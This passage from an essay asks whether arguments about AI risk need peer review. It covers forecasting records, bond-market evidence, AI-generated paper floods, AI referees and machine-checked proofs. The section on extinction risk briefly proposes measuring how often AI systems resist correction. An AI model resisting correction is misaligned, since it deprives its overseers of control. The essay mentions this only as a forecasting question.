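| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold medal | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters especially. The experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. The outcomes were closer to one surprise than four, because they mostly reflected language models improving faster than people expected. The combined ratio in favor of the experts' view of AI is therefore probably far nearer to 3 than to 65, which is roughly the result of multiplying the four ratios. A ratio of 65 would be strong evidence, but multiplying is valid only if the outcomes were independent.

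The superforecasters' caution helped them more on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all the questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individually, neither did better than assuming that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but still no better than assuming that trends would continue.

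Superforecasters don't share the worriers' fears, as Cowen says, but their forecasting record gives little reason to adopt their view of extinction risk. The institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks.

### What interest rates can reveal

Share prices are a poor guide to what investors think about transformative AI. An economic boom could raise them, but fear of extinction would lower them, and higher interest rates could lower them even in a boom. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, proposed looking at real interest rates (interest rates adjusted for inflation) instead. People who expect to be either far richer or dead in 20 years have little reason to save now. If savings become scarce for either reason, borrowers have to offer higher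 real rates.

In its simplest form, the relationship is

*r* ≈ *ρ* + *θg* + *δ*,

where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's preference for having things sooner, *g* is the growth of consumption per person and *δ* is the yearly chance that everyone dies. The curvature parameter *θ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, as it did in Growiec and Prettner's model. With *ρ* at 1%, *θ* at 1, growth of 1% and no risk of extinction, the real rate is 2%, which is fairly normal for a rich country. If everyone expected growth of 30%, it would be 31%.

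Chow and colleagues also checked the theory against inflation-linked bonds, which pay a fixed return on top of inflation. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. These periods overlap, so there are fewer independent observations than there seem to be.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first published this test as a forum post, which is awkward for anyone who wants to use it on Cowen's behalf. They noted that real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly wrong.

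The 31% figure assumes that investors are certain. Suppose instead that they see a chance *p* that, before a bond pays out in *h* years, everyone will be dead or so rich that the money hardly matters. The bond is then worth a fraction *p* less today, which raises its yearly return by about

−ln(1 − *p*) / *h*.

| Chance of extinction or extreme wealth before the bond pays | Increase in a 10-year rate | Increase in a 30-year rate |
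|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 percentage points | 0.4 |
| 20% | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 6.9 | 2.3 |

For most of 2025, inflation-linked US government bonds paid about 2% over ten years and about 2.5% over thirty. Those rates are strong evidence against a widespread belief that transformative AI will probably arrive within a decade. They are much weaker evidence against a belief in a 10% risk of extinction over thirty years, which would add less than half a percentage point to the thirty-year rate. That rate had risen by about one percentage point since early 2023. Belief in a 26% chance of extinction or extreme wealth could explain the rise by itself, but so could larger government deficits.

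### Can investors price something they haven't thought about?

Market prices are only informative if investors have considered the question. Readers of the forum post *AGI and the EMH* (efficient market hypothesis) argued about whether bond traders had thought about transformative AI at all. If they hadn't, we can't infer anything about it from low interest rates.

A few well-informed investors could still correct the price if they could profit from doing so. Someone who expects interest rates to soar can bet against long-term bonds, but they might have to keep paying for the bet for years, and a recession could bankrupt them first. If they are right about extinction, they can spend the winnings only if other investors agree with them before it happens. They may get the money when they need it least if they are right about a boom. So it's not surprising if people who fear AI haven't moved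 the bond market.

Economists also disagree about how much rates should rise. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) carried the objection that growth from AI might take the form of goods nobody can buy today, such as a much longer life, and that people might save to afford them. Chow and colleagues accept that in this case the prospect of a boom wouldn't raise rates, though the prospect of extinction still would. Greater uncertainty would also push rates down, because people save more when they are unsure of the future.

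By contrast, Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models a case in which people's share of the automated economy depends on how rich they are when transformative AI arrives. People therefore compete to build up wealth beforehand, and one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%.

Studying how interest rates respond to news might avoid some of these problems. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined US government bonds at the time of 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term rates fell around the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected AGI sooner.

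On the simple theory, yields should have risen instead. They would fall only if an impressive new model led investors to expect slower growth, or to think extinction and extreme abundance less likely. The first version of the paper came out in 2025 and covered releases in 2023 and 2024. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) responded to it by answering the question in the title with "No". In the July 2026 version, Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors may well take transformative AI seriously, since news about it moves bonds that have no direct connection to AI. They also offer other explanations for the fall in yields. For example, the gains from AI might go to rich households that save a lot, or AI might improve the government's finances and make its debt safer.

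*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), by Daniel Björkegren, makes the pattern even harder to explain. Bond yields fell after companies released closed models, but rose after releases of models that anyone could download. Until economists can explain both results, bond prices give Cowen little support beyond showing that most investors aren't confidently expecting a transformation soon.

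### A refereed forecast that nobody can score yet

Acemoglu made the best-known forecast to come through ordinary academic channels. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, which he released as a working paper in 2024 and then published in the journal *Economic Policy*, he estimated that AI would raise productivity by no more than about 0.66% over ten years. He got this figure by multiplying the share of the economy's tasks that AI would affect by the average saving on those tasks.

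He took the view that AI could help with 19.9% of tasks, and that using it would be profitable for 23% of those within ten years, which makes about 4.6%. AI would save 27% of the labour cost of each task, and labour is a little over half of total costs, so the overall saving would be about 14.4%. Then

4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%.

The 19.9% came from ratings of job tasks in a 2023 preprint by researchers at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, a different technology from the chatbots and agents that most people now mean by AI. The 27% was an average from experiments with early tools for writing and customer support. Acemoglu had little other evidence in 2024, but these inputs describe what AI could do around 2023. If AI were profitable for half of the exposed tasks and saved 50% on labour, the same method would give about 2.7%.

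Acemoglu's ten-year forecast runs until about 2034, so it's too early to say whether he was right, and the early evidence is mixed. Todd (2026) says in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that workers were using AI for 5.7% of their tasks by the end of 2025. That is more than Acemoglu's 4.6%, although using AI for a task doesn't necessarily make the task much cheaper. Todd also says AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment so far, which is what Acemoglu would expect.

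### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, scored a range of forecasts in October 2026, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most, and that experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd thinks a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well. This complicates Goldman's advice to look at experts' interests, since the leaders had the most to gain from sounding optimistic.

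Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to earn a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

The biggest miss was in research mathematics. A survey in December 2024 asked over 1,000 researchers with papers at leading AI conferences when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, and their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published its AI's solution to one such problem in September 2026. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few who predicted this, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". The surveyed researchers had all passed peer review, which made them experts on machine learning but not good at predicting its progress.

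This scoring is limited evidence because Todd chose which forecasts to include, and most of them concern test scores or revenue. They also cover a single period in which nearly everything moved in one direction, so someone who was simply enthusiastic about AI would have scored well without understanding why it was improving.

Test scores may also exaggerate what AI can do at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared forecasts with data on how OpenAI's staff used AI between June and October 2026. The length of real tasks that AI could complete reliably grew much more slowly than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania grants that people who predicted fast improvement were right, but asks where the economic growth and job losses are.

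### The record of AI 2027

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario, *AI 2027*, in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. In February 2026, they estimated that its measurable parts were happening at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July they raised the figure to about 75%. They had expected AI to score 85% on a test of software repairs by mid-2025, but the best system scored 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly beat their forecast, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted.

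That is a good record for a detailed story about a fast-moving technology, even though critics had found serious flaws in the model behind its dates. The model was wrong about some things, but most people made a larger mistake by expecting much slower progress.

The forecasters' dates have changed a lot. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), changed little. METR then estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had in the past, mostly because of help from AI. In response, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast in November that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in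 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. It also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

The forecasters read METR's estimate as putting AI's contribution to the speed of progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The estimate also counted against their model, because less than three months earlier even its most aggressive version had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance. One of their new methods keeps only the model's runs that match the speed-up. That makes sense if the model is right and something unlikely happened, but if the model is wrong, the remaining runs may be wrong too. The forecasters wrote that they hadn't reached strong conclusions about why it failed. Several simpler methods gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, so the forecast depends less on this method.

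Mowshowitz thought some people were overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had redacted METR's analysis of what might slow progress down, and that the published report lacked some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. Referees bound by confidentiality could have checked those findings, which public critics can't read, so Cowen's kind of review would have an advantage over a comment section here.

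### Informal essays, right and wrong

Some influential essays about AI are now old enough to judge. In May 2020 the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen published *The Scaling Hypothesis*, which argued that larger neural networks trained on more data would keep acquiring new abilities, and that most researchers were ignoring the evidence. Over the following years AI companies trained such networks, which did acquire new abilities. The essay was right about a central question in the field, but it made few predictions with dates, so nobody can score it precisely.

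Kokotajlo's 2021 blog post *What 2026 Looks Like* was more specific. He anticipated American limits on AI chip exports and much of the rise of chatbots. He also expected AI to play the negotiation game Diplomacy at an expert level in 2025, but Meta's system came close in 2022.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He thought it strikingly plausible that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2027, a claim fewer people would now dismiss. Using a simple extrapolation, he also projected that one big technology company would be earning $100 billion a year from AI by about the middle of 2026. By Todd's figures, OpenAI and Anthropic together reached that level in July. Aschenbrenner mostly extended trends, the same method that the tournament's forecasters had failed to beat.

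Other informal forecasts failed. Around 2000, Yudkowsky wrote online that self-improving AI was most likely to arrive in 2020 and that a war fought with nanotechnology would come before 2015. He has since disowned what he wrote before 2002. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says that Cotra's 2020 report on computing power correctly predicted that more computing power would drive progress, but that its central date for AGI, in the 2050s, now looks about twenty years too late.

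AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions. By August 2026, four of the five it could settle had proved wrong, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Marcus's *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* quotes the writer Casey Mock's judgment that the worriers' predictions have been wrong "nearly without exception". That judgment is hard to reconcile with Todd's results if Mock means predictions about what AI can do.

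Lists like these depend on who compiles them. If 1,000 people each make five predictions that have an even chance of coming true, about 31 will get all five right by luck, and readers will hear about those 31 and credit them with insight. A list of predictions that attracted attention has the opposite bias, because bold claims with short deadlines get more attention than careful ones and are more likely to fail. *AI 2027* is a fairer test than most because it was famous before anyone knew how its predictions would turn out.

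A fair comparison would also include refereed papers that made predictions about AI over the same years, but economists and machine learning researchers rarely put dated forecasts in journal articles. Informal writers have a public record partly because they were willing to be specific. This counts in their favour because it lets readers see when they were wrong.

### From test scores to extinction

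A forecaster's good record on AI progress helps show how soon very capable AI will arrive, which is one part of the argument for existential risk. It is much weaker evidence about whether that AI will have dangerous goals or whether people could stop it. Among Carlsmith's reviewers, Kokotajlo and Thorstad disagreed enormously about the risk but hardly at all about when advanced AI would be feasible. Kokotajlo's success so far with *AI 2027* doesn't settle their disagreement about the risk.

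Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists shows that someone can be broadly right about a technology and wrong about its effects. Hinton, a Nobel laureate and now one of the most prominent people warning about AI, predicted in 2016 that computers would replace radiologists within five years. In Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), he says that regulators have now approved about a hundred AI systems for reading scans. But when scans became cheaper to read, hospitals ordered more of them. Hinton had also misunderstood the job, because he based his idea of it on a former student who only read scans and never talked to people.

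People who predict extinction and people who predict that everything will be fine could both make the same kind of mistake about governments, companies and armies. Forecasters could test both groups sooner by asking about the steps between a capable AI and a disaster, such as how often AI systems resist correction, how quickly developers notice, and how much authority armies give these systems. Such questions can be answered within a year or two, though the adversarial collaboration suggests that even good answers will change few minds.

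## What is publication worth now that AI writes papers and checks proofs?

AI was already changing the value of a refereed paper at the end of 2025, when Cowen asked people worried about AI to write for referees. Researchers can now produce papers much faster than other people can review them, so editors have less time for each one. But software also makes some mistakes easy to find, and a computer can confirm a long mathematical proof in less time than an editor needs to find a willing referee.

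### More papers than reviewers can read

ArXiv, the preprint server where Hendrycks and Toner-Rodgers posted their papers, received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that the September 2026 submissions came with almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators. According to The Insider (2026), submissions to the artificial intelligence section grew more than sixfold in two years.

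In 2025 arXiv stopped taking review articles and position papers in computer science unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. 404 Media quotes arXiv's complaint about papers that were "little more than annotated bibliographies". A position paper argues for a view instead of reporting a result, as does a lot of writing about AI catastrophe. For such papers, arXiv now enforces something close to Cowen's demand. If Hendrycks wrote his preprint today and moderators classed it as a position paper, he would need a journal or conference to accept it first. An author whose subject puts editors off could be shut out of arXiv too and have only a blog left. A preprint server for the social sciences went further and paused new papers on AI, including theories about its future, for 90 days unless a refereed journal had accepted them.

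In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who leave clear signs that they never checked what an AI wrote, such as invented references or a chatbot's offer to make changes. 404 Media reports that Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told authors that in such cases "we can't trust anything in the paper". After the ban, a reputable refereed venue must accept an author's papers before arXiv will take them, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*.

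Since 1 October, each person has also been limited to two new submissions a month. Rejected papers count towards the limit, but a paper with several authors counts only against the one who uploads it, so five colleagues taking turns can still submit ten a month. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap. It protects moderators' time, but it isn't evidence that the remaining papers are more likely to be right.

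Conferences have the same problem, and they do have to judge the papers. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years, and its organizers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. The public list has 1,665, even though the organizers limited each person to five. Submissions to ICLR, the machine learning conference whose reviews Huang analyzed, rose from 12,000 to 20,000 and then to 60,000 in two years.

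The STOC organizers worry that people can now use AI to solve important open problems without understanding the problem, the field or why anyone cared. So they require a 20–30-minute video in which an author explains the work on screen. Authors can use AI to prepare the slides, but not to give the talk. Reviewers can reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean that anyone looked at the proof.

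A video like this works more like a seminar than a referee's report, because it tests the author as well as the paper. The organizers have also ended anonymous submission, partly so that authors will stand behind their work. But names can sway reviewers. In the experiment with Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, reviewers were much kinder to the same paper when they saw the name of Smith, the Nobel laureate.

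### Will AI swamp the economics journals?

Scott Cunningham of Baylor University expects economics journals to fare badly. In *Claude Code 27*, he counts about 12,000 active researchers who send 39,000 submissions a year to 87 journals, which have room for 3,800 articles. An economist could go from three submissions a year to ten for about $3,200 in journal fees and AI subscriptions. In *Claude Code 29*, he showed how easy producing a paper has become by having AI write a whole one, on marijuana legalization and the labour market, in about three and a half hours while he watched Netflix.

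By Cunningham's figures, about one submission in ten succeeds, so an economist who sends three papers a year can expect 0.3 publications, and one who sends ten can expect about one. But if all 12,000 economists send ten, journals receive 120,000 papers and accept about 3% of them. Everyone is back to 0.3 publications a year and has spent more to get there. If submissions rise fivefold, he expects acceptance rates at the top five journals to fall from 5% to 1% or less, and desk rejections to rise from half of submissions towards 90%. With so little time per paper, editors would rely more on the author's university and reputation.

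Joshua Gans, who had earlier collected famous economists' stories of rejection, doesn't expect this to happen. He spent a year trying to write papers faster with AI and concluded that the part that makes a paper good can't be rushed. A good researcher predicts which lines of work will succeed and drops the others. Gans thinks experienced editors can quickly see when nobody has made those choices. He also expects journals to raise their standards, as they did after computers made statistics easy. Kenneth Arrow once told him that, before computers, he had to invert an eight-by-eight matrix by hand to run a single regression.

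Finally, Gans argues that researchers answer questions before anyone needs the answers, which he calls "presearch", because answers take so long to produce. If people can get an answer from an AI on the day they need it, then on his account mass-produced papers are worth little, universities will stop rewarding them, and economists will have no reason to flood the journals.

The earlier illustration shows how much depends on whether Gans is right about editors. In it, 200 of 1,000 submitted arguments were sound, and journals published 60 of those along with 80 unsound ones. Suppose AI adds another 4,000 submissions, of which only 5% are sound, and the journals still have 140 places. If they remain three times as likely to accept a sound argument as an unsound one, the sound share of what they publish falls from 43% to 21%. Readers would also learn even less from the fact that an argument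 was unpublished, since it would have a 7.6% chance of being sound, compared with 8% for all submissions. To keep the sound share of published arguments at 43%, journals would have to become nearly nine times as likely to accept a sound argument as an unsound one.

So far Cunningham looks right about the volume, at least in computer science. The evidence on quality is mixed. Cunningham cites a project at the University of Zurich whose fully automated economics papers won only 4.7–7.6% of comparisons with articles of the standard of the *American Economic Review*, which supports Gans. But most economists publish in less selective journals, and Cunningham thinks the real test is whether automated papers get past the editors there. In theoretical computer science, Feige (2026) says in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that AI is already producing, almost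 entirely by itself, a growing amount of work that matches the papers at major conferences. Gans may have been describing a limit of the AI models available at the time.

Some of the people who answered David Krueger in 2023 said that turning their ideas about AI risk into papers was too tedious. That excuse is much weaker now that AI can write the papers. But anyone can also use AI to produce a competent-looking paper arguing that AI will kill everyone, or that it won't, so readers can no longer take careful formatting and a full list of references as signs of effort.

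### When the referee is a machine

Reviewers use AI too. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Weixin Liang and colleagues, 2024) estimated that AI had written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text of reviews at four AI conferences after ChatGPT came out. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline. Pangram Labs, which sells software that detects AI text, estimated that 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were written entirely by AI.

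A review written by AI may be competent, but an editor who receives three of them may have only one opinion. Three independent reviewers as good as those in the experiment at *The BMJ* would have about a 64% chance of catching any particular major error. If all three instead paste in comments from the same model, they all miss whatever it misses, so three reviews are no more likely to catch the error than one.

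Authors can get the same help before they submit. In March 2026, Cowen wrote in *When will “the research paper” disappear in economics?* that people could already use Refine, a service that comments on manuscripts, to judge the quality of all past papers. He gave no figure for how often Refine is right, and enthusiastic users can't supply one because they notice the mistakes it finds but not the ones it misses.

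*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son et al., 2025) tested AI models on 83 papers containing 91 errors serious enough to require a correction or retraction. The best model found 21% of the errors, and only 6% of the problems it reported matched one of them. Those models are now far out of date, and in 2026 a verification firm had newer ones check 100 articles from the top economics journals. A person confirmed at least one grave error in a tenth of the articles. AI referees can therefore find serious mistakes that human referees missed, but nobody knows how many more such mistakes the other articles contained.

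The organizers of STOC offered authors automated feedback for the 2026 conference, on condition that nobody would store their papers or train a model on them. Google, which supplied the model, reported that 97% of the authors it surveyed found the comments helpful. Woodruff described the scheme in *An Experimental Program for AI-Powered Feedback at STOC*, a post on Scott Aaronson's blog. A commenter asked whether anyone had tried the tool on the bogus P versus NP solutions that Aaronson must receive every day. The question matters because, to know what an AI referee's approval is worth, we need to know how often it approves nonsense as well as how often authors like its advice.

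Even an accurate AI referee becomes less useful as a filter once every author can use it. Authors can revise until it finds no more problems. This improves the papers, but nearly all of them then pass, so passing no longer helps a reader tell them apart. The remaining errors are the ones the AI doesn't detect.

A program can look up every reference in a paper in seconds, so journals have no excuse for skipping that check. According to ChatAI, a study in *The Lancet* of 2.5 million biomedical papers found invented references in one of every 2,828 papers in 2023 and one of every 277 in early 2026.

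Using AI models to referee arguments about AI also creates a conflict of interest that doesn't arise with papers on cancer drugs or wages. The companies with the strongest models make money from the technology whose safety is in dispute. Goldman advised novices to look at an expert's interests, and the same advice applies to a model that one of these companies trained. It isn't obvious which way the bias would go, since some of the companies also warn about the danger. An editor could use models from several companies and test each on altered versions of both alarming and reassuring essays.

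### What a computer-checked proof guarantees

Mathematicians have a much stricter kind of automatic check. They can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, where each step must follow from definitions, axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel then checks every step, rather than estimating whether the proof is plausible, as an AI model might. If one step is missing, the kernel will not accept the theorem as proved.

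As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, the proof checker Lean has had bugs, like any other software, but programmers have written its kernel separately in several languages, and two versions are unlikely to share a bug. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's model, Claude, and provided about 17 million lines of Lean, more than any human could read. The non-profit that develops Lean ran the checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day.

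Formal proofs used to be far too laborious for this. The mathematician Floris van Doorn told Spektrum (*Beweisprüfer und KI*) that translating a single textbook page took days or weeks, even when the system already contained all the concepts. Peter Scholze, one of the world's leading mathematicians, asked for a computer check in 2020 because nobody else knew the area well enough to be sure of his proof. It took half a year to confirm that the proof was right. In 2023 Timothy Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Terence Tao posted a proof of an important conjecture about adding sets of numbers. A loose group of volunteers finished checking it in Lean within a month (Quanta Magazine, *‘A-Team’ of Math Proves a Critical Link Between Addition and Sets*, 2023), before most journals would have found referees.

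The kernel can't check whether the formal statement means what the author says it means. Lean's whole numbers from zero upwards include no negative numbers, for instance, so it has to give 3 − 5 some other value, and it gives 0. For every such number *n*, Lean will therefore accept that

*n* − (*n* + 1) = 0,

although in ordinary arithmetic the answer is −1. Someone who missed this convention could prove a theorem in Lean and announce a different one. An assumption that nothing can satisfy causes a similar problem. "Every AI that always obeys and sometimes disobeys is safe" is a true statement in formal logic, because no such AI exists.

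So people still need to read the definitions and the final statement, which is usually much less work than reading the proof. The Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines to state with Lean's standard definitions, even if a proof took millions.

### A hypothesis that fell in days and a proof that journals couldn't settle

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned a puzzle called 3-SAT, which has *n* switches and a list of conditions, each involving at most three switches. The question is whether any setting of the switches satisfies every condition. Trying all the settings takes about 2^*n* attempts. Cleverer methods reduce the 2 to a smaller number, but the hypothesis was that for some number *c* greater than 1, every method needs at least about *c*^*n* steps in the worst case. Hundreds of papers relied on it to show that other problems are hard. To refute it, someone had to find a method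 whose running time eventually falls below *c*^*n* for every such *c*, however close to 1.

An internal OpenAI model found a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 16 October 2026. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that Lean confirmed the proof the next day and that OpenAI released it on GitHub on 26 October. Anthropic published its own refutation a few hours later. Within two days, Port told the audience of Estonia's public broadcaster, in *OpenAI tehisaru kummutas eksponentsiaalse aja hüpoteesi*, that the hypothesis was false. Port added that some mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists were advising people to remember the day so they could tell their grandchildren about it.

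No journal was involved in this proof, and referees could have added little to the certainty that the exponential time hypothesis was false. They might have pointed out that the Lean version proves a slightly weaker time bound than the written paper, as Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* does. The weaker bound is enough to refute the hypothesis, but someone who needs the paper's exact bound can't rely on Lean for it.

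Experts still had plenty to do. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis, and Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted it, organized an independent review. They asked OpenAI for all its raw data and wrote that nobody should take their participation as certification. According to SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*, they worked unpaid, and Williams said they had signed no confidentiality agreement. In an AFP interview carried in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, Impagliazzo said he would have preferred a human to find the proof, because people can share how they thought of it, which is often worth more than the solution.

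The day before the release, an independent panel of mathematicians called AGMAI had advised AI companies not to choose which experts see a result first. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* lists the panel's reasons, which include unequal access and borrowed reputation. The panel wanted companies to use scholarly repositories, add Lean proofs and explain how they chose the problems. That explanation would help readers judge how good the AI is. Failures on thousands of other problems wouldn't make a correct proof wrong, but they would make it much weaker evidence of general ability.

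Shinichi Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture had the opposite history. The conjecture is about whole numbers with *a* + *b* = *c* and no common factors. Multiply together the different prime numbers that divide *a*, *b* or *c*, using each prime only once, and call the result *R*. For 5 + 27 = 32, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so *R* is 30, slightly less than *c*. The conjecture says that *c* is rarely much larger than *R*. More exactly, for any positive number *ε*, only finitely many examples have

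*c* > *R*^(1 + *ε*).

Mochizuki, of Kyoto University, posted his proof on his own website in 2012. It ran to hundreds of pages and used a theory he had built largely by himself. In 2018 Scholze and another German mathematician, Jakob Stix, spent a week with him in Kyoto and concluded that one step, Corollary 3.12 of the third paper, had a gap that no small change could repair. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood the theory. In 2020 his own institute's refereed journal announced that it had accepted the papers, and it published them the next year. Mochizuki was the journal's chief editor but took no part in the decision.

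Publication changed few minds. At the end of 2025, most number theorists still didn't accept the proof, and Mochizuki himself had become interested in using Lean to settle the argument. The dispute has been about this proof, not whether the conjecture is true. Specialists already knew which step they disputed, so they learned little from anonymous referees' approval of it. With a complete Lean proof, the critics would have to accept that step or show that the formal statement was wrong.

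### Claims that readers can check for themselves

In a case like the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the author gives readers the means to check the claim, so it hardly matters where the claim appears. For most claims about AI, the author can supply only part of what readers need to check them.

| What the author publishes | What others can check directly | What still takes judgment or trust |
|---|---|---|
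| A computer-checked proof | Every step | Whether the formal statement means what the author says |
| A simulation with its code | Whether the code produces the results | Whether its assumptions describe the world |
| A statistical study with its data | Whether the results follow from the data | Whether the data are real and measure the right thing |
| A dated forecast | The arithmetic now, and the outcome later | The probabilities until then |
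| A conceptual argument | Some of the reasoning | The premises, and whether the words keep one meaning |

The code for the forecast behind *AI 2027* was public, so titotal could run it and the authors could find their bug. But running code could not show whether each doubling really takes 10% less time than the last. Toner-Rodgers's paper shows the limit of open data, since a student willing to invent an experiment can also invent a file of results.

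A calculation shows how much a perfect check of the reasoning would help. Let *v* be the chance that an argument's conclusion follows from its premises, and *p* the chance that the premises are all true if it does. The argument is sound with probability

*v* × *p*.

Suppose *v* is 80%. In pure mathematics, where the premises are accepted axioms and theorems, *p* is close to 1, so a computer check raises the chance that the argument is sound from about 80% to nearly 100%. For an argument that AI will cause a catastrophe, a reader might set *p* at 10%, and the same check would raise the chance only from 8% to 10%. Even if Growiec and Prettner formalized every equation of their model in Lean, readers would still disagree about how likely an AI is to end up with a goal that takes no account of oxygen.

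Readers therefore need the most help with forecasts and conceptual arguments, where referees also have the least evidence to judge by. Automatic checks could still improve refereeing there by giving referees more time to examine the premises. Once software has checked the algebra, an editor can ask a specialist in training methods whether one assumption is plausible, instead of asking two economists for their overall opinion of the paper.

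### Cowen and the end of the research paper

In March 2026, about three months after he told the worriers to write refereed papers, Cowen wondered how long the research paper would last. He expected that anyone would soon be able to use AI to tweak or improve a published paper. He asked whether economists still needed the *American Economic Review* to certify the best papers when they could just ask the AIs. Researchers might submit data and code, he thought, and let each reader request the paper they wanted. He suggested giving tenure to people who build such systems.

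Cowen was moving away from conventional publication himself. New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen has thrown in the towel* (2026) notes that he released his new monograph on the history of economics free online that month, with an AI version that readers can question. His posts contributed to an argument on X about what academics are for. According to Past Speaks, he had come to represent a wider fear that the refereed article is a "dead format walking". It also cited the political scientist Alexander Kustov, who argues that academics may soon be writing mainly for AI models.

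In May Cowen went further and proposed, in a passage quoted on New Savanna, that a paper end with buttons, one to update it with the latest data and another to rerun it under five other plausible specifications. He said an AI "meta-paper" could eventually answer any question about the subject. He found it "funny, and tragic" that some readers were still obsessed with publishing papers.

His critics can fairly ask why people worried about AI should spend years on a format he expects to disappear, to win the approval of journals he thinks economists may no longer need. He could reply that he was predicting the future of economics, and that until it arrives he wants everyone to face the tests that exist now. He could also say that he cares more about careful, independent criticism than about who provides it. That would be consistent with the year-end episode, where he was open to AI-written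 referee comments.

That reply preserves much of his position, but it changes what he is asking for. If the aim is careful criticism, an argument can receive it without a journal, so "this has not been through peer review" is no longer an objection by itself. The critic has to name a check that the author could have used and didn't.

His second button would suit existing models of AI risk very well. A reader who used it to see how much the acceptable risk of extinction changes with *θ* and with people's starting consumption would understand Growiec and Prettner's model better than most people who read the published article. The first button wouldn't help estimate how likely a catastrophe is, because there are no new data on extinctions to add.

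Cowen also doesn't need to wait for the worriers to act. Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI and a dozen expert reviews of it are public. Cowen could give the report to Refine, publish its comments, and see whether they include anything the reviewers missed.

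## What standard do courts, scientific assessments and governments use?

A judge with a trial to run, or a government deciding whether to restrict a technology, cannot wait for an academic literature to develop before choosing which experts to listen to. Several such institutions have written rules for making this choice, and each had to decide how to treat work that had not been peer reviewed.

### Expert witnesses in American courts

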